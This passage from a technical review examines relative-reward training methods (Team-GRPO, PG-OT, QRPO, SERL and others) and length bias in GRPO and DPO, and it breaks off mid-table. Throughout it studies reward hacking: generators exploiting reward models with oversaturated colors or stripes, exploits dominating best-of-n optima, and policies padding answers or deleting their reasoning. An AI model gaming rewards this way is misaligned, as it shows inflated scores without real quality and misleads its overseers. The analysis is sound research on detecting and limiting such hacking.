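Two equally good answers get an advantage of zero whether they are different or identical. If their qualities differ, a larger distance between them only strengthens the preference for the better one. In exact calculations with varied qualities and distances, GRPO with the best λ reached 11%, 89% and 96% of the achievable group reward in groups of two, four and eight, respectively.

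### How Team-GRPO assigns credit

Team-GRPO measures what each answer adds to its group. Let R(S) be the total reward of a set of answers S, calculated as if S were the whole group. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = R(group) − G/(G − 1) · R(group without answer i)

This equals G times the change answer i makes to the group's average reward. The second term does not depend on answer i, so it is a neutral baseline, and the average update follows the true gradient.

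For example, suppose a group contains three copies of answer A and one answer B, all of quality 1, and the bonus is the share of groupmates that differ. Each A gets a reward of 1.33 and B gets 2, for an average of 1.5. Without B the average would be 1, so B's advantage is 4 · (1.5 − 1) = +2. Without one of the copies of A the average would be 1.67, so each copy's advantage is 4 · (1.5 − 1.67) = −0.67. GRPO's advantages, +0.5 for B and −0.17 for each A, have the same signs, but GRPO gives the bonus only a third as much weight relative to differences in quality.

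For bonuses based on pairwise distances, Team-GRPO needs no extra model calls, since the distances are already available. If a judge scores the group as a whole, the method needs G more judgments per group. In a group of two, removing one answer leaves nothing to compare the other with, so the algorithm estimates the baseline from the remaining answer and the rest of the batch. The updates are also somewhat noisier than in ordinary group-relative training. In one exact calculation, their variance was 1.1 to 2.1 times as large for the tested groups of four or more.

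### Survey answers and open-ended prompts

Gao and colleagues next trained the model to reproduce the spread of human opinion in GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the distribution of answers in many countries. The model answered as a randomly chosen adult from a given country. The reward for answer y was

2 · t(y) − share of groupmates that gave the same answer

where t(y) is the share of respondents who chose y. The group's average reward is highest when the policy's distribution matches t. In groups of two, GRPO cancels the penalty for repetition and leaves only 2 · t(y), which favors the most popular answer.

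The table shows the squared error between the model's answers and the survey results on 510 unseen questions. The untrained model's error was 0.20.

| Training | Groups of two | Groups of four | Groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

In groups of two, GRPO made the model worse than it was before training. On 97% of the test items, at least 90% of the model's samples gave the same answer. Training without subtracting the group mean did better, reaching 0.13. Poly-EPO, an earlier method, also follows the true gradient but needs groups larger than two. It matched Team-GRPO where the researchers could run it.

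The other test used open-ended requests from NoveltyBench, and the reward was quality multiplied by diversity. Each model answered each of 400 prompts ten times. "Utility" is the sum of the quality of the answers that differ from earlier ones, with less weight on later answers.

| Training | Distinct answers out of ten | Utility | Quality of the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.33 | 4.01 | 7.58 |
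| GRPO, groups of two | 2.65 | 3.44 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of two | 4.56 | 4.61 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, groups of eight | 3.51 | 4.12 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of eight | 4.55 | 4.68 | 8.70 |

When asked for a random prime number below 50, the model trained with GRPO in groups of two answered 23 in seven of ten attempts, while the Team-GRPO model gave six different primes. GRPO also moved the policy further from the starting model, but Team-GRPO still did better at checkpoints with equal KL divergence.

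These experiments measure lost diversity and a changed objective, not the exploitation of a faulty scorer. GRPO did improve individual answers, as Claude Sonnet 5.5, which was not involved in training, rated the first answer 5.11 before training and 5.82 after GRPO in groups of two. Team-GRPO uses the same quality scores as GRPO, so it would not protect against a faulty scorer either. If several hacks scored well, it would spread probability over them.

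### Choosing how to measure the mismatch

A reward for matching a distribution also depends on how one measures the mismatch. *MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) compares four measures. Each answer belongs to a category, such as the language it is written in, and each category has a target share p* and an actual share p in the group. An answer's reward is the rate at which the mismatch falls as its category becomes more common. The table gives the rewards in a group of 16 when the target share is 20%.

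| Measure of mismatch | Reward | Category has 1 of 16 answers | Category has 8 of 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | p* − p | +0.14 | −0.30 |
| Forward KL divergence | p*/p − 1 | +2.20 | −0.60 |
| Reverse KL divergence | log(p*/p) | +1.16 | −0.92 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | ½ · log((p* + p)/(2p)) | +0.37 | −0.18 |

These rewards already account for a category's effect on the whole distribution, so the appropriate α is 0. GRPO's α in groups of 16 is −1/15, which is close to 0, and these rewards do not lose half the signal.

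The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve math problems in five human languages and programming problems in five programming languages. When they rewarded only correctness, the model's answers concentrated in Chinese on GSM8K, in Spanish on MATH (a set of competition problems) and in Python on the programming set, CodeContests. Adding a distribution reward prevented this. The harder of the two target distributions called for equal shares of three languages and none of the other two. The table gives the median Jensen–Shannon divergence from that target, where 0 is a perfect match. The accuracy range covers all four measures and both targets.

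| Dataset | Squared error: mismatch | Reverse KL: mismatch | Accuracy with matching | Accuracy with correctness only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.022 | 0.006 | 80.2–84.0% | 86.7% |
| MATH | 0.029 | 0.007 | 38.1–45.4% | 46.7% |
| CodeContests | 0.095 | 0.006 | 31.7–35.2% | 37.9% |

Reverse KL gave the closest match in five of the six combinations of dataset and target, but forward KL did best in a simpler task where every listed option was correct. The weight on the distribution reward mattered about as much as the choice of measure. The harder programming target excluded Python and C++, the model's strongest languages, so some loss of accuracy is expected.

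In some runs, a category that the target included nearly disappeared, with its share falling below 2%. None of the four rewards can reliably fix this, because they act only on answers the policy produces. When all the answers in a group belong to one category, their distribution rewards are equal and cancel out. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore began by training the model on correct solutions in all five languages, but this did not fully prevent the problem.

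## Targets set by optimal transport

Training can also aim for particular scores instead of a particular mix of answers. Pareto-guided optimal transport (PG-OT), Ba and colleagues' method for image generators, finds the best combinations of scores that the starting model already reaches on a prompt and moves the scores of weaker images toward them. Because the model has already reached these targets, they should remove the incentive to chase ever higher scores. But in the published experiments, the targets alone did not prevent hacking.

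### Moving points at the lowest cost

Optimal transport is the problem of moving one set of points onto another at the lowest total cost. Suppose two reward models score pictures for detail and color. Two weak pictures, A and B, score (1, 4) and (4, 1), and two good ones, P and Q, score (4, 8) and (8, 4). If the cost of a move is the squared distance between the scores, the four possible moves cost:

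| | To P (4, 8) | To Q (8, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| From A (1, 4) | 25 | 49 |
| From B (4, 1) | 49 | 25 |

The plan with the lowest total moves A to P and B to Q, for a total of 50 instead of 98. Each weak picture therefore moves toward the good picture that shares its strength. If the two sets differ in size, the plan splits the points' weight so that every weak picture sends an equal share of the total and every target receives an equal share.

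With only one score per picture, sorting both sets replaces the search for a matching. The lowest score in one set goes with the lowest in the other, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on.

### How PG-OT works

Ba and colleagues combine four reward models. CLIP and ICT measure how well a picture matches its prompt, while HPS and HP predict human taste. The group calls ICT and HP strong because they chose the picture that people preferred about 88% of the time, and calls HPS (73%) and CLIP (60%) weak. Both strong models come from the group's own earlier work, as does one of the two datasets behind these figures.

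Training works as follows:

1. The starting model generates 50 pictures for each prompt, and the four reward models score them.
2. One picture dominates another if it scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. The algorithm keeps the scores of the pictures that no other picture dominates. These form the prompt's Pareto frontier.
3. In the offline stage, the policy generates new pictures, and the algorithm selects those that every frontier picture dominates. It finds the cheapest plan for moving their scores onto the frontier. The loss is the cost of this plan, the sum of each squared distance times the weight moved.
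4. Every 100 steps, a vision-language model, GPT-4o, inspects pictures for signs of hacking. If it finds any, it removes the reward model it considers responsible and returns training to an earlier checkpoint.
5. Once the remaining reward models seem stable, the online stage begins. The targets for each picture are now the pictures in the current batch that dominate it.

In the online stage, the loss is the average squared distance between a single picture and its targets. There is no real transport problem to solve, because with one picture the only possible plan sends an equal share to each target.

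PG-OT calculates how a change in the picture would change each score and passes this information back into the generator, instead of using GRPO or advantages. It can do this because the reward models are neural networks. This signal is much more detailed than a single number per picture, but it presumably also makes flaws in the reward models easier to find.

Squared distances also depend on the scale of each reward. On one prompt, the standard deviation was 0.09 for ICT scores and 0.0006 for HP scores. A typical difference in ICT would add over 20,000 times as much to the cost as a typical difference in HP. The same kind of imbalance affects summed rewards under GRPO. The published formula does not rescale the scores, but training improved HP far more reliably than ICT, so the implementation may rescale them.

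### The argument against a global target

Earlier methods for training image generators typically minimize

C − Σₖ wₖ · Rₖ

where Rₖ is the picture's score on reward k, wₖ is that reward's weight, and C is a constant meant as an upper limit on the total. Samples of 50 pictures for each of 20 prompts support Ba and colleagues' objection that the highest reachable score differs between prompts. If C is higher than any acceptable picture can score on some prompt, they argue, the policy has to produce unacceptable pictures to get closer to C.

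C has no effect on training with this loss, because the gradient of a constant is zero. Even a separate C for every prompt would lead to the same updates. The policy raises the score too far because the loss always falls as the score rises. C would matter in a squared loss, (C − R)², whose gradient is zero once the score reaches C. The case for PG-OT is therefore that its loss has a stopping point that the starting model can reach.

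The proof in the paper's appendix has gaps too. In it, a picture counts as hacked if at least one of its scores exceeds the maximum for acceptable pictures and its quality is below that of every acceptable picture. Pushing the total reward past the acceptable maximum is supposed to produce both conditions, but neither follows. If acceptable pictures score (1, 0) or (0, 1), a picture that scores (0.9, 0.9) exceeds their maximum total without exceeding 1 on either reward. The drop in quality is also assumed rather than derived. It would follow if "acceptable" meant every picture above some quality threshold, but then it would be true by definition. The claim that weak reward models are easier to hack is also an assumption.

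### How far the frontier limits the target

In the offline stage, no target score can exceed the highest score among the starting model's 50 pictures. Best-of-50 sampling has a KL divergence of 2.9 from the starting policy, so the policy can reach such scores without changing much. In the online stage, the limit rises as the policy improves, because the targets come from the current batch.

The targets, however, are scores, so a policy can reach those of a good picture either by making a similar picture or by adding a pattern that exploits the reward models. Hacking did occur in the offline stage. At step 200, GPT-4o detected oversaturated colors and vertical stripes, removed HPS and returned training to step 100. At step 600, it removed CLIP because of blurred textures. The online stage began only after step 800, with ICT and HP.

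HPS may not have caused the first failure. On a prompt that Ba and colleagues use to illustrate hacking by HPS, the average HPS score fell from 0.256 at step 100 to 0.224 at step 500, while the ICT score rose from 0.78 to 0.87. Quality fell as the ICT score rose, which suggests that ICT was the cause instead. In a separate test on 200 samples, GPT-4o agreed with human experts 90.5% of the time.

A frontier can also contain hacks from the start. The picture with the highest score on any one reward is always on the frontier, however bad it looks. If 1% of the starting model's pictures contain an exploit, about 40% of prompts will have at least one such picture among their 50. Adding rewards makes the frontier less selective. On average, it would contain 4.5 of the 50 pictures with two statistically independent rewards and 19 with four.

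Suppose a hack with scores of (12, 4) joins P and Q in the earlier example. The hack dominates Q and removes Q from the frontier, so the optimal plan now moves B toward the hack. The pull on B's first score doubles because the distance grows from 4 to 8. A squared cost gives extreme targets more influence, whereas a bounded reward like PAR limits the influence of extreme scores. If the hack scored (12, 0), Q would stay on the frontier, but the hack would not dominate A or B. By the paper's formula, neither A nor B would count as a weak picture, and the prompt would provide no signal. The most harmful hacks are therefore those that raise one score without lowering the others.

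### Results on Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo

Ba and colleagues measure success with two rates. The joint domination rate is the share of pictures that score higher than the untrained model's picture on every reward, and the joint collapse rate is the share that score lower on every reward. If training made no real change and the rewards were independent, both rates would be about 6% with four rewards, and the domination rate would be 25% with two.

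| Training | Better on ICT and HP | Better on all four | Worse on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| HP only | 36.15% | 13.73% | 4.11% |
| Weighted sum of all four rewards | 28.31% | 13.42% | 2.57% |
| Separate frontier limit for each reward, no transport | 28.25% | 10.78% | 6.68% |
| PG-OT, online stage only | 21.51% | 9.38% | 4.04% |
| PG-OT, offline stage only | 34.07% | 7.35% | 7.23% |
| PG-OT, offline stage with GPT-4o | 38.54% | 14.89% | 4.29% |
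| Full PG-OT | 47.98% | 17.10% | 2.39% |

The offline stage alone is the best test of transport targets as a defense, and it did badly. It beat the weighted sum on the two strong rewards, but only 7.35% of its pictures improved on all four rewards, and about as many got worse on all four. Letting GPT-4o remove reward models doubled the share that improved. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from detecting hacks and removing reward models.

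Offline transport probably added about 6 points on the measure for the two strong rewards. The paper's ablation lists 18.15% on this measure without transport, which would imply a much larger gain. However, that row's other two figures are identical to those for separate frontier limits, so both rows probably describe the same run. The row for separate frontier limits lists 28.25%, which is more plausible because it is close to the product of that run's win rates on ICT and HP.

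The figure for the best baseline, the model trained only on HP, is also doubtful. That model beat the untrained one on ICT for 52.45% of pictures and on HP for 90.26%, so at least 42.71% must have improved on both, but the paper reports 36.15%. Unless the measures treat ties differently, PG-OT's lead over this baseline is at most 5.3 points rather than 11.8.

PG-OT trained on the ICT and HP rewards throughout, so the first column shows how well it raised its own training rewards. No baseline trained jointly on only these two. The closest comparison, a model made by averaging the weights of separately trained models, reached 26.10%.

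Better evidence comes from ten human annotators, who compared pictures for 300 prompts. They preferred PG-OT to the untrained model in 76% of comparisons, to the weighted sum in 80% and to HP-only training in 61%. All seven reported win rates are multiples of 1/93, which suggests that each is based on 93 judgments and has a standard error of 4 to 5 points. PG-OT also had the highest average on three scorers not used in training. PG-OT therefore seems to be a real improvement, but the human study does not separate the effect of optimal transport from the effect of removing two reward models.

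On language models, as mentioned earlier, a simplified version of these targets collapsed to the easier reward.

### Quantile rewards

For language models, a simpler method related to optimal transport replaces an answer's score with its quantile, the share of the starting model's answers to the same prompt that score no higher. This spreads the starting model's scores evenly between 0 and 1 and keeps their order. Matching values in sorted order this way solves optimal transport in one dimension. The quantile is also the answer's win rate against the starting model.

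*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (QRPO; Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) uses quantiles to avoid having to estimate a normalizing constant. The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β), then divides by this constant, Z, so that the probabilities sum to 1. For ordinary rewards, Z is very hard to estimate. With normally distributed scores and β = 0.1, estimating it would take around 10⁴⁰ sampled answers. With quantile rewards, Z is always β · (e^(1/β) − 1). QRPO can therefore calculate the optimal probability of any single answer and train the policy to match it, without comparing pairs or generating new answers during training.

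The formula also shows how common a hack can become. Suppose a hack makes up 0.1% of the starting model's answers and always gets the highest scores. At the optimum, its share rises to only 1.0% with β = 0.1, no matter how far its scores exceed the others. With β = 0.003, it rises to 28%. Matrenok and colleagues note that the optimal policy resembles best-of-n with n = 1/β + 1, which gives n = 11 for β = 0.1 and n = 334 for β = 0.003. Quantile rewards therefore share a weakness of best-of-n, in which flawed answers that score highest eventually dominate as n grows. The researchers obtained most of their best models with weak penalties, where β is small.

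Their main experiments measured quality. After training on UltraFeedback, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached a length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate of 49.8% with QRPO, 47.0% with SimPO (a variant of DPO), and 39.4% with DPO. With a Mistral model, all three methods reached 38.8%. These runs used only three reference answers per prompt, so the reward had only four possible values. The experiments compared the best finished models and did not follow a run until its reward and quality diverged.

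*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) estimates the quantile from 100 reference answers and trains with PPO. At equal KL divergence from the starting model, the method matched or beat others on win rate. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may share the smaller reward model's flaws.

The paper also includes a test titled "Calibration Reduces Reward Hacking". The researchers added a phrase such as "Sure" to the preferred answers in the training data, then tested the reward models on pairs where the worse answer contained the phrase. The calibrated reward model was more accurate. But Balashankar and colleagues prove that calibration preserves the order of the answers to a prompt, so calibration alone cannot correct a wrong choice between two answers, and any gain must come from something else, such as a difference in how the reward models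 were trained. The test also involves no policy that could exploit the reward.

### Transport between distributions of answers or tokens

*Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) introduced an earlier method called AOT. Like DPO, AOT learns from a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers, but it does not need a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt. For each answer, it computes how much more likely the answer is under the policy than under the starting model. It sorts these values separately for preferred and rejected answers, matches them by position, and penalizes matches where the preferred value is not sufficiently higher. For example, if the preferred answers have values of 1, 4 and 6 and the rejected answers have values of 2, 3 and 5, AOT matches 1 with 2, 4 with 3, and 6 with 5, and penalizes the first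 match most.

On AlpacaEval, AOT raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 17.1% to 31.3%, while DPO reached 27.4%. This shows that the model's answers improved, but it doesn't show that the method resists exploitation. Melnyk and colleagues acknowledge that the method may amplify biases in its data. If preferred answers share an irrelevant feature, matching whole distributions does not remove it.

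Methods from 2026 apply transport at other points in training. *PLOT* (Zhu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) moves the model's distribution over tokens toward tokens that are more frequent in preferred answers than in rejected ones. Its transport cost depends only on the length of each token's vector in the model, although it is meant to reflect meaning, so moving weight between two unrelated tokens with equally long vectors has zero transport cost. Adding PLOT's loss to DPO lowered the success rate of one type of attack on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 25.75% to 16.92%. The attacks were designed to elicit harmful text, so the result doesn't show whether a policy would exploit the token target.

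*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi et al., 2026) uses optimal transport to compare the policy's whole distribution of harm scores with that of a reference policy. Comparing the distributions at every quantile is more likely to reveal a few catastrophic answers that an average could hide. The comparison still relies on the harm scores being accurate.

*Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with a transport cost between token distributions. This limits how far the policy moves but sets no target for its reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses transport distance to define a range of plausible true rewards around the proxy, so that training can allow for the proxy's errors.

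*JKO-GRPO* (2026) adds optimal transport to GRPO for policies that control robots. Within a group, a sampled action moves toward another only if the gain in advantage exceeds the transport cost. Nearby actions would therefore move toward a high-scoring exploit first, and distant ones only if its advantage were large enough. If all the advantages are equal, nothing moves, as in ordinary GRPO.

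## Length bias under relative rewards

Length bias is a convenient test of comparative rewards because token counts are exact, answers to the same prompt usually differ in length, and many scorers favor longer ones. GRPO's original loss can also make answers longer, regardless of the scorer, because it penalizes long wrong answers too weakly. Comparing answers within a group doesn't correct the scorer's preference for length or the weak penalty.

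### How a preference for length survives comparison

Suppose a reward model's score is the answer's quality q plus a bonus of c points for each of its ℓ tokens:

rᵢ = qᵢ + c · ℓᵢ

Subtracting the group mean, marked by a bar, gives

rᵢ − r̄ = (qᵢ − q̄) + c · (ℓᵢ − ℓ̄)

Only the bonus for the average length cancels. The table shows four answers with a bonus of 0.3 points per 100 tokens.

| Quality | Tokens | Score | Quality minus mean | Length bonus minus mean | Score minus mean | Standardized score | Standardized win rate |
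|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 200 | 3.6 | +0.30 | −0.45 | −0.15 | −1.34 | −1.34 |
| 2.8 | 300 | 3.7 | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.05 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| 2.6 | 400 | 3.8 | −0.10 | +0.15 | +0.05 | +0.45 | +0.45 |
| 2.4 | 500 | 3.9 | −0.30 | +0.45 | +0.15 | +1.34 | +1.34 |

When a reward favors longer answers, the worst answer in a group can get the highest advantage. Ranking the answers doesn't fix this, because the longer of two answers still wins whenever the bonus for its extra tokens exceeds how much worse it is.

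Comparison within the group also doesn't register growth in length that all the answers share. If all four answers become 500 tokens longer, their advantages stay the same, so nothing counteracts further growth. With a fixed reference answer and a sigmoid, as in PAR, the incentive to add length would fade. An answer as good as the reference but 1,000 tokens longer would score 3 points higher and receive a reward of 0.95, so more padding would add little to the reward.

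*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) measured the preference for length in five reward models, using 64 answers to each of 512 prompts from AlpacaEval. With all prompts pooled, the correlation between score and length had an average magnitude of 0.316, compared with 0.103 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the apparent bias therefore seems to come from differences between prompts, which a relative reward removes. But four of the five models still favored longer answers to the same prompt.

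A correction fitted across prompts can leave this remaining bias in place. Huang and colleagues (2025) estimate the typical score at each length and subtract it. In tests by Lamparth and colleagues, this reduced the correlation over all prompts to 0.037, but the average magnitude of the within-prompt correlation rose slightly to 0.116, and three of the models began to score shorter answers higher. Another method finds the direction in a reward model's internal representation that separates long from short answers to the same prompt, then removes it. This lowered the average within-prompt correlation to 0.035. For four of the five reward models, best-of-64 answers chosen with the corrected model won more than half of their length-adjusted comparisons against answers chosen with the original. Fein helped develop this method and also co-wrote the study that tested it.

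A higher score for a longer answer is not always an error. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a test in which two models gave concise, default or detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios. Between the concise and detailed versions, the median answer grew from about 500 to 1,900 characters with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from about 820 to 2,500 with Qwen3.8-Max, and both models' scores rose. The graders used lists of criteria, which a longer answer has more chances to meet, and some of the extra text presumably improved the answers.

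*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) recommends estimating a judge's preference for length with a statistical model that predicts the judge's verdicts from the difference in length and other factors, such as which model wrote each answer. AlpacaEval's length correction, which Fu and colleagues used in the PAR comparison, is similar. The estimated effect can still reflect useful content in the longer answers as well as bias, so human verdicts on the same answers help show how much the extra length is worth.

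### The length divisor in GRPO's loss

GRPO can favor long wrong answers even when the reward ignores length. In its original form, the algorithm averages over the tokens of each answer before it averages over the group. Without clipping, the update is

(1/G) · Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) · Σₜ Aᵢ · ∇ log π(yᵢ,ₜ | x, earlier tokens)

where |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer i and yᵢ,ₜ is its token at position t.

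Suppose two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, and one has 100 tokens while the other has 1,000. Each token of the short answer gets a weight of −1/100 = −0.01, and each token of the long one gets −1/1,000 = −0.001. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so training also pushes the whole short answer down ten times as strongly. If both answers were right and had equal positive advantages, training would push the short one up ten times as strongly. Dividing by length therefore favors shorter right answers and longer wrong ones.

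The average answer does not necessarily get longer. Consider a group with a short and a long right answer and a short and a long wrong one, with the same lengths as before. The weights on their log-probabilities are +0.01, +0.001, −0.01 and −0.001, so they cancel for each length. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that difficult training questions push length up because the policy gives more wrong answers. But GRPO's advantages sum to zero, so when there are more wrong answers, each one's negative advantage is closer to zero. If length is unrelated to correctness, the weights for each length still cancel on average.

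*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) also concludes that right and wrong answers roughly balance in GRPO, so the bias has little effect there. The bias matters more in GSPO, a variant that computes one probability ratio for the whole answer instead of one per token. In GSPO, right answers dominate the update, and the policy's answers tend to become shorter.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed the correction called Dr. GRPO. It divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens, instead of the answer's own length, and it no longer divides by the standard deviation. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Answers became longer under both algorithms as the reward rose. When the reward began to level off, GRPO's answers kept growing, but Dr. GRPO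 limited this growth. Dr. GRPO's wrong answers on five mathematics benchmarks were also much shorter, and its accuracy was no lower. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining showed a similar contrast.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning without supervised examples, gave steadily longer answers during training, and many observers saw this as a sign that its reasoning was developing. Liu and colleagues argue that the loss may explain part of the growth. However, their experiment removed both divisors at once, so it does not isolate the effect of dividing by length.

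The flaw also occurs outside group comparison. Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source PPO implementations they examined divided the loss by the answer's length, although PPO's formula does not. They suspect the habit comes from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and the division is harmless.

Later evidence supports the narrower claim about wrong answers. When *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) applied GRPO's per-answer averaging to Qwen3-1.7B-Base, wrong answers tended to be much longer than right ones. Some of this gap would probably exist anyway, since harder questions take more work and lead to more mistakes. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training on both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than training on right answers alone, even with a simpler method based on supervised training.

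The correction seems to affect length more than accuracy. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared what models learn from right and wrong answers, then repeated the experiment with the Dr. GRPO loss and found the same performance trends. DAPO instead divides the summed loss by the total number of tokens in the group, so a token's weight no longer depends on the length of its own answer.

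### Length exploitation in DPO

Park and colleagues (2024) studied length bias in DPO, which probably comes from how DPO scores answers. Its implicit reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. This logarithm is a sum over tokens. If every token becomes 1% more likely than under the reference model, the sum is about 1 for a 100-token answer and 10 for a 1,000-token answer. When the preferred answers in the data are usually longer, DPO can raise their rewards above those of the rejected answers by making long text more likely, without learning what made the preferred answers better.

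Sampling new pairs during training does not solve the problem. *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-8B with an online version of DPO, in which the model generated answers and judged the pairs itself. The average length of its summaries rose from 1,066 to 1,797, and its AlpacaEval answers grew from 3,100 to 3,429 on average.

A scorer can also reward short answers. In the same study, Ou and colleagues used GRPO to train a model on ROUGE-L, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with that of a human-written one. The average length fell to 248, and GPT-4o chose summaries from the researchers' own method 99.17% of the time. They blame unreliable human summaries or reward hacking.

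### Length penalties relative to the group

Developers often add a penalty for long answers, and the penalty can itself be relative. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) describes the version for Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It depends on an answer's position between the shortest and the longest in its group:

position = (ℓᵢ − ℓ_min) / (ℓ_max − ℓ_min)

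In each group, the shortest answer has position 0 and the longest has position 1, and the reward falls as the position rises. The penalty adapts to the prompt because it compares a long proof only with other attempts at the same proof. But it ignores absolute differences, so lengths of 500, 510 and 520 tokens have the same positions as lengths of 500, 5,000 and 9,500. And since every group with unequal lengths has a shortest answer, the pressure to be shorter never stops.

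Kimi k1.5's penalty also encourages wrong answers to be shorter, which risks phantom advantages in groups where every answer is wrong. A related method, Efficient Reasoning, rewards brevity only in correct answers and compares each one's length with the mean and spread of lengths among the correct answers. According to *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, this method preserves accuracy better.

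*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) points out that even a length penalty on correct answers can make some of them less likely when most of the group is correct. Suppose every answer loses half a point multiplied by the ratio of its length to the group's average length. If 8 of 16 answers are correct, a correct answer falls below the group's mean reward only when it is more than twice the average length. If 15 are correct, it falls below the mean once it is more than 12.5% longer than average, and training then makes it less likely. The paper proposes choosing the penalty's strength so that an answer with full reward and average length never has a negative advantage, though longer correct answers still can.

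RLRR, the ranking method from Niu and colleagues, ranks shorter correct answers above longer ones. Loosening this rule steadily improved performance, but the rule made the model less dependent on long answers. When the researchers capped answer length at test time, RLRR's performance dropped less than GRPO's.

### Comparing only answers of similar length

SERL, the method from Ou and colleagues, controls length inside the comparison. One model writes four answers to a prompt and then judges every pair four times, twice in each order. An answer's reward is its share of wins, with two changes:

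1. A win counts only if the winner's length is more than 80% and less than 120% of the loser's.
2. A win that counts is worth the loser's length divided by the winner's, so shorter winners earn more.

An answer that beats a 100-token answer earns 0.91 of a win if it has 110 tokens, 1.11 if it has 90, and nothing if it has 130. The limits on length difference also favor the shorter answer in some pairs. If two answers have 81 and 100 tokens, a win for the shorter one is worth 1.23, but a win for the longer one doesn't count because it is 23% longer.

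The algorithm still counts excluded comparisons in the denominator when it calculates the share of wins, so in a group with lengths of 500, 520, 540 and 900 tokens, the 900-token answer earns zero however good it is. This discourages sudden jumps in length. Length can still grow gradually, because a judge that always picks the longer answer would give the most reward to the longest of four answers with 100, 105, 110 and 115 tokens.

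In the ablation on summaries, average length passed 1,000 tokens within a few iterations without the length rule, but stayed near 600 with it. Ou and colleagues report no win rate for the version without the rule, so the experiment shows that the rule controls length but not that it improves the summaries.

With the rule, Qwen3-8B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 52.37% to 59.90%, and its average answer length fell slightly, from 3,100 to 3,017. Its summaries became 12% longer and its stories 21% longer than before training. GPT-4o preferred SERL's summaries to those from the online DPO model in 55.17% of comparisons, although SERL's were about a third shorter.

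### Three length rewards in one judge-trained model

A judge cannot control the length of text it doesn't see. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti et al., 2026) describes an unreleased experiment in which the Indian company Gnani.AI ran into this problem. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and a 26-billion-parameter judge compared each answer with its two neighbors in a ring, which took only 16 judgments. Each answer appeared once in each position, which canceled position bias. The judge had to rank the two answers in every pair, so a group never ended in a complete tie.

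The judge saw only the final answers, so the length of the hidden reasoning drifted. The researchers tried three rewards to control it:

| Length reward | Length of reasoning | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for the shortest reasoning | Average fell from 6,020 characters to zero | Judge's score improved |
| Two-sided ramp toward a target length | Fell by 60% | AIME score fell by more than 25 points |
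| Penalty only above a generous limit | No pull toward a particular length | Judge's score held up |

Because the bonus went to the shortest reasoning, the policy kept shortening its reasoning until none was left. The problem was not visible in the judge score, which rose, apparently because many open-ended requests need little reasoning. The two-sided ramp had a stopping point, but it also penalized long reasoning on problems that required it. A one-sided limit allows any length below it. Raj and colleagues report these results only briefly, without repeated runs.

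Training against the judge also changed the visible answers. The model improved by 13.2 points on the coding test LiveCodeBench and by 8.8 on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro. But on tasks that require copying a short answer from a passage, it lost 24 to 38 points of F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. The correct answer still appeared about as often, but the conversational style that suited the judge had spread to these tasks, so the model put the answer in a sentence, adding a median of 9 to 17 tokens.

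Translation got worse for another reason. When the target language was English, the share of outputs in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, often because the model copied the source text.

Adding rewards from automatic checks did not fix these problems. The judge was meant to score 70% of prompts, and programs that check mathematics and multiple-choice answers were meant to score the other 30%. But the training software discarded 35% to 49% of the program-checked groups because all their answers passed or all failed. It kept every judged group, so the judge scored about 80% of the remaining groups. Training the model instead to imitate its earlier version's token probabilities recovered 81% of the performance lost on six benchmarks.

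### When a length penalty changes other behavior

A penalty can reduce length and still make the policy worse. Lamparth and colleagues call one form of this reward bias substitution: correcting one bias moves the policy along another unwanted feature, without improving real quality. They tested it by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on the reward

reward-model score − λ · (number of tokens) / 100

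Each group had four answers of at most 256 tokens, and training lasted 600 steps. The researchers used penalties of λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four runs for each. To measure confidence, they had the policy answer trivia questions and state the probability that its answer was correct. In the table, "confidence as a guide" is the chance that a correct answer has a higher stated probability than a wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence is uninformative.

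| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
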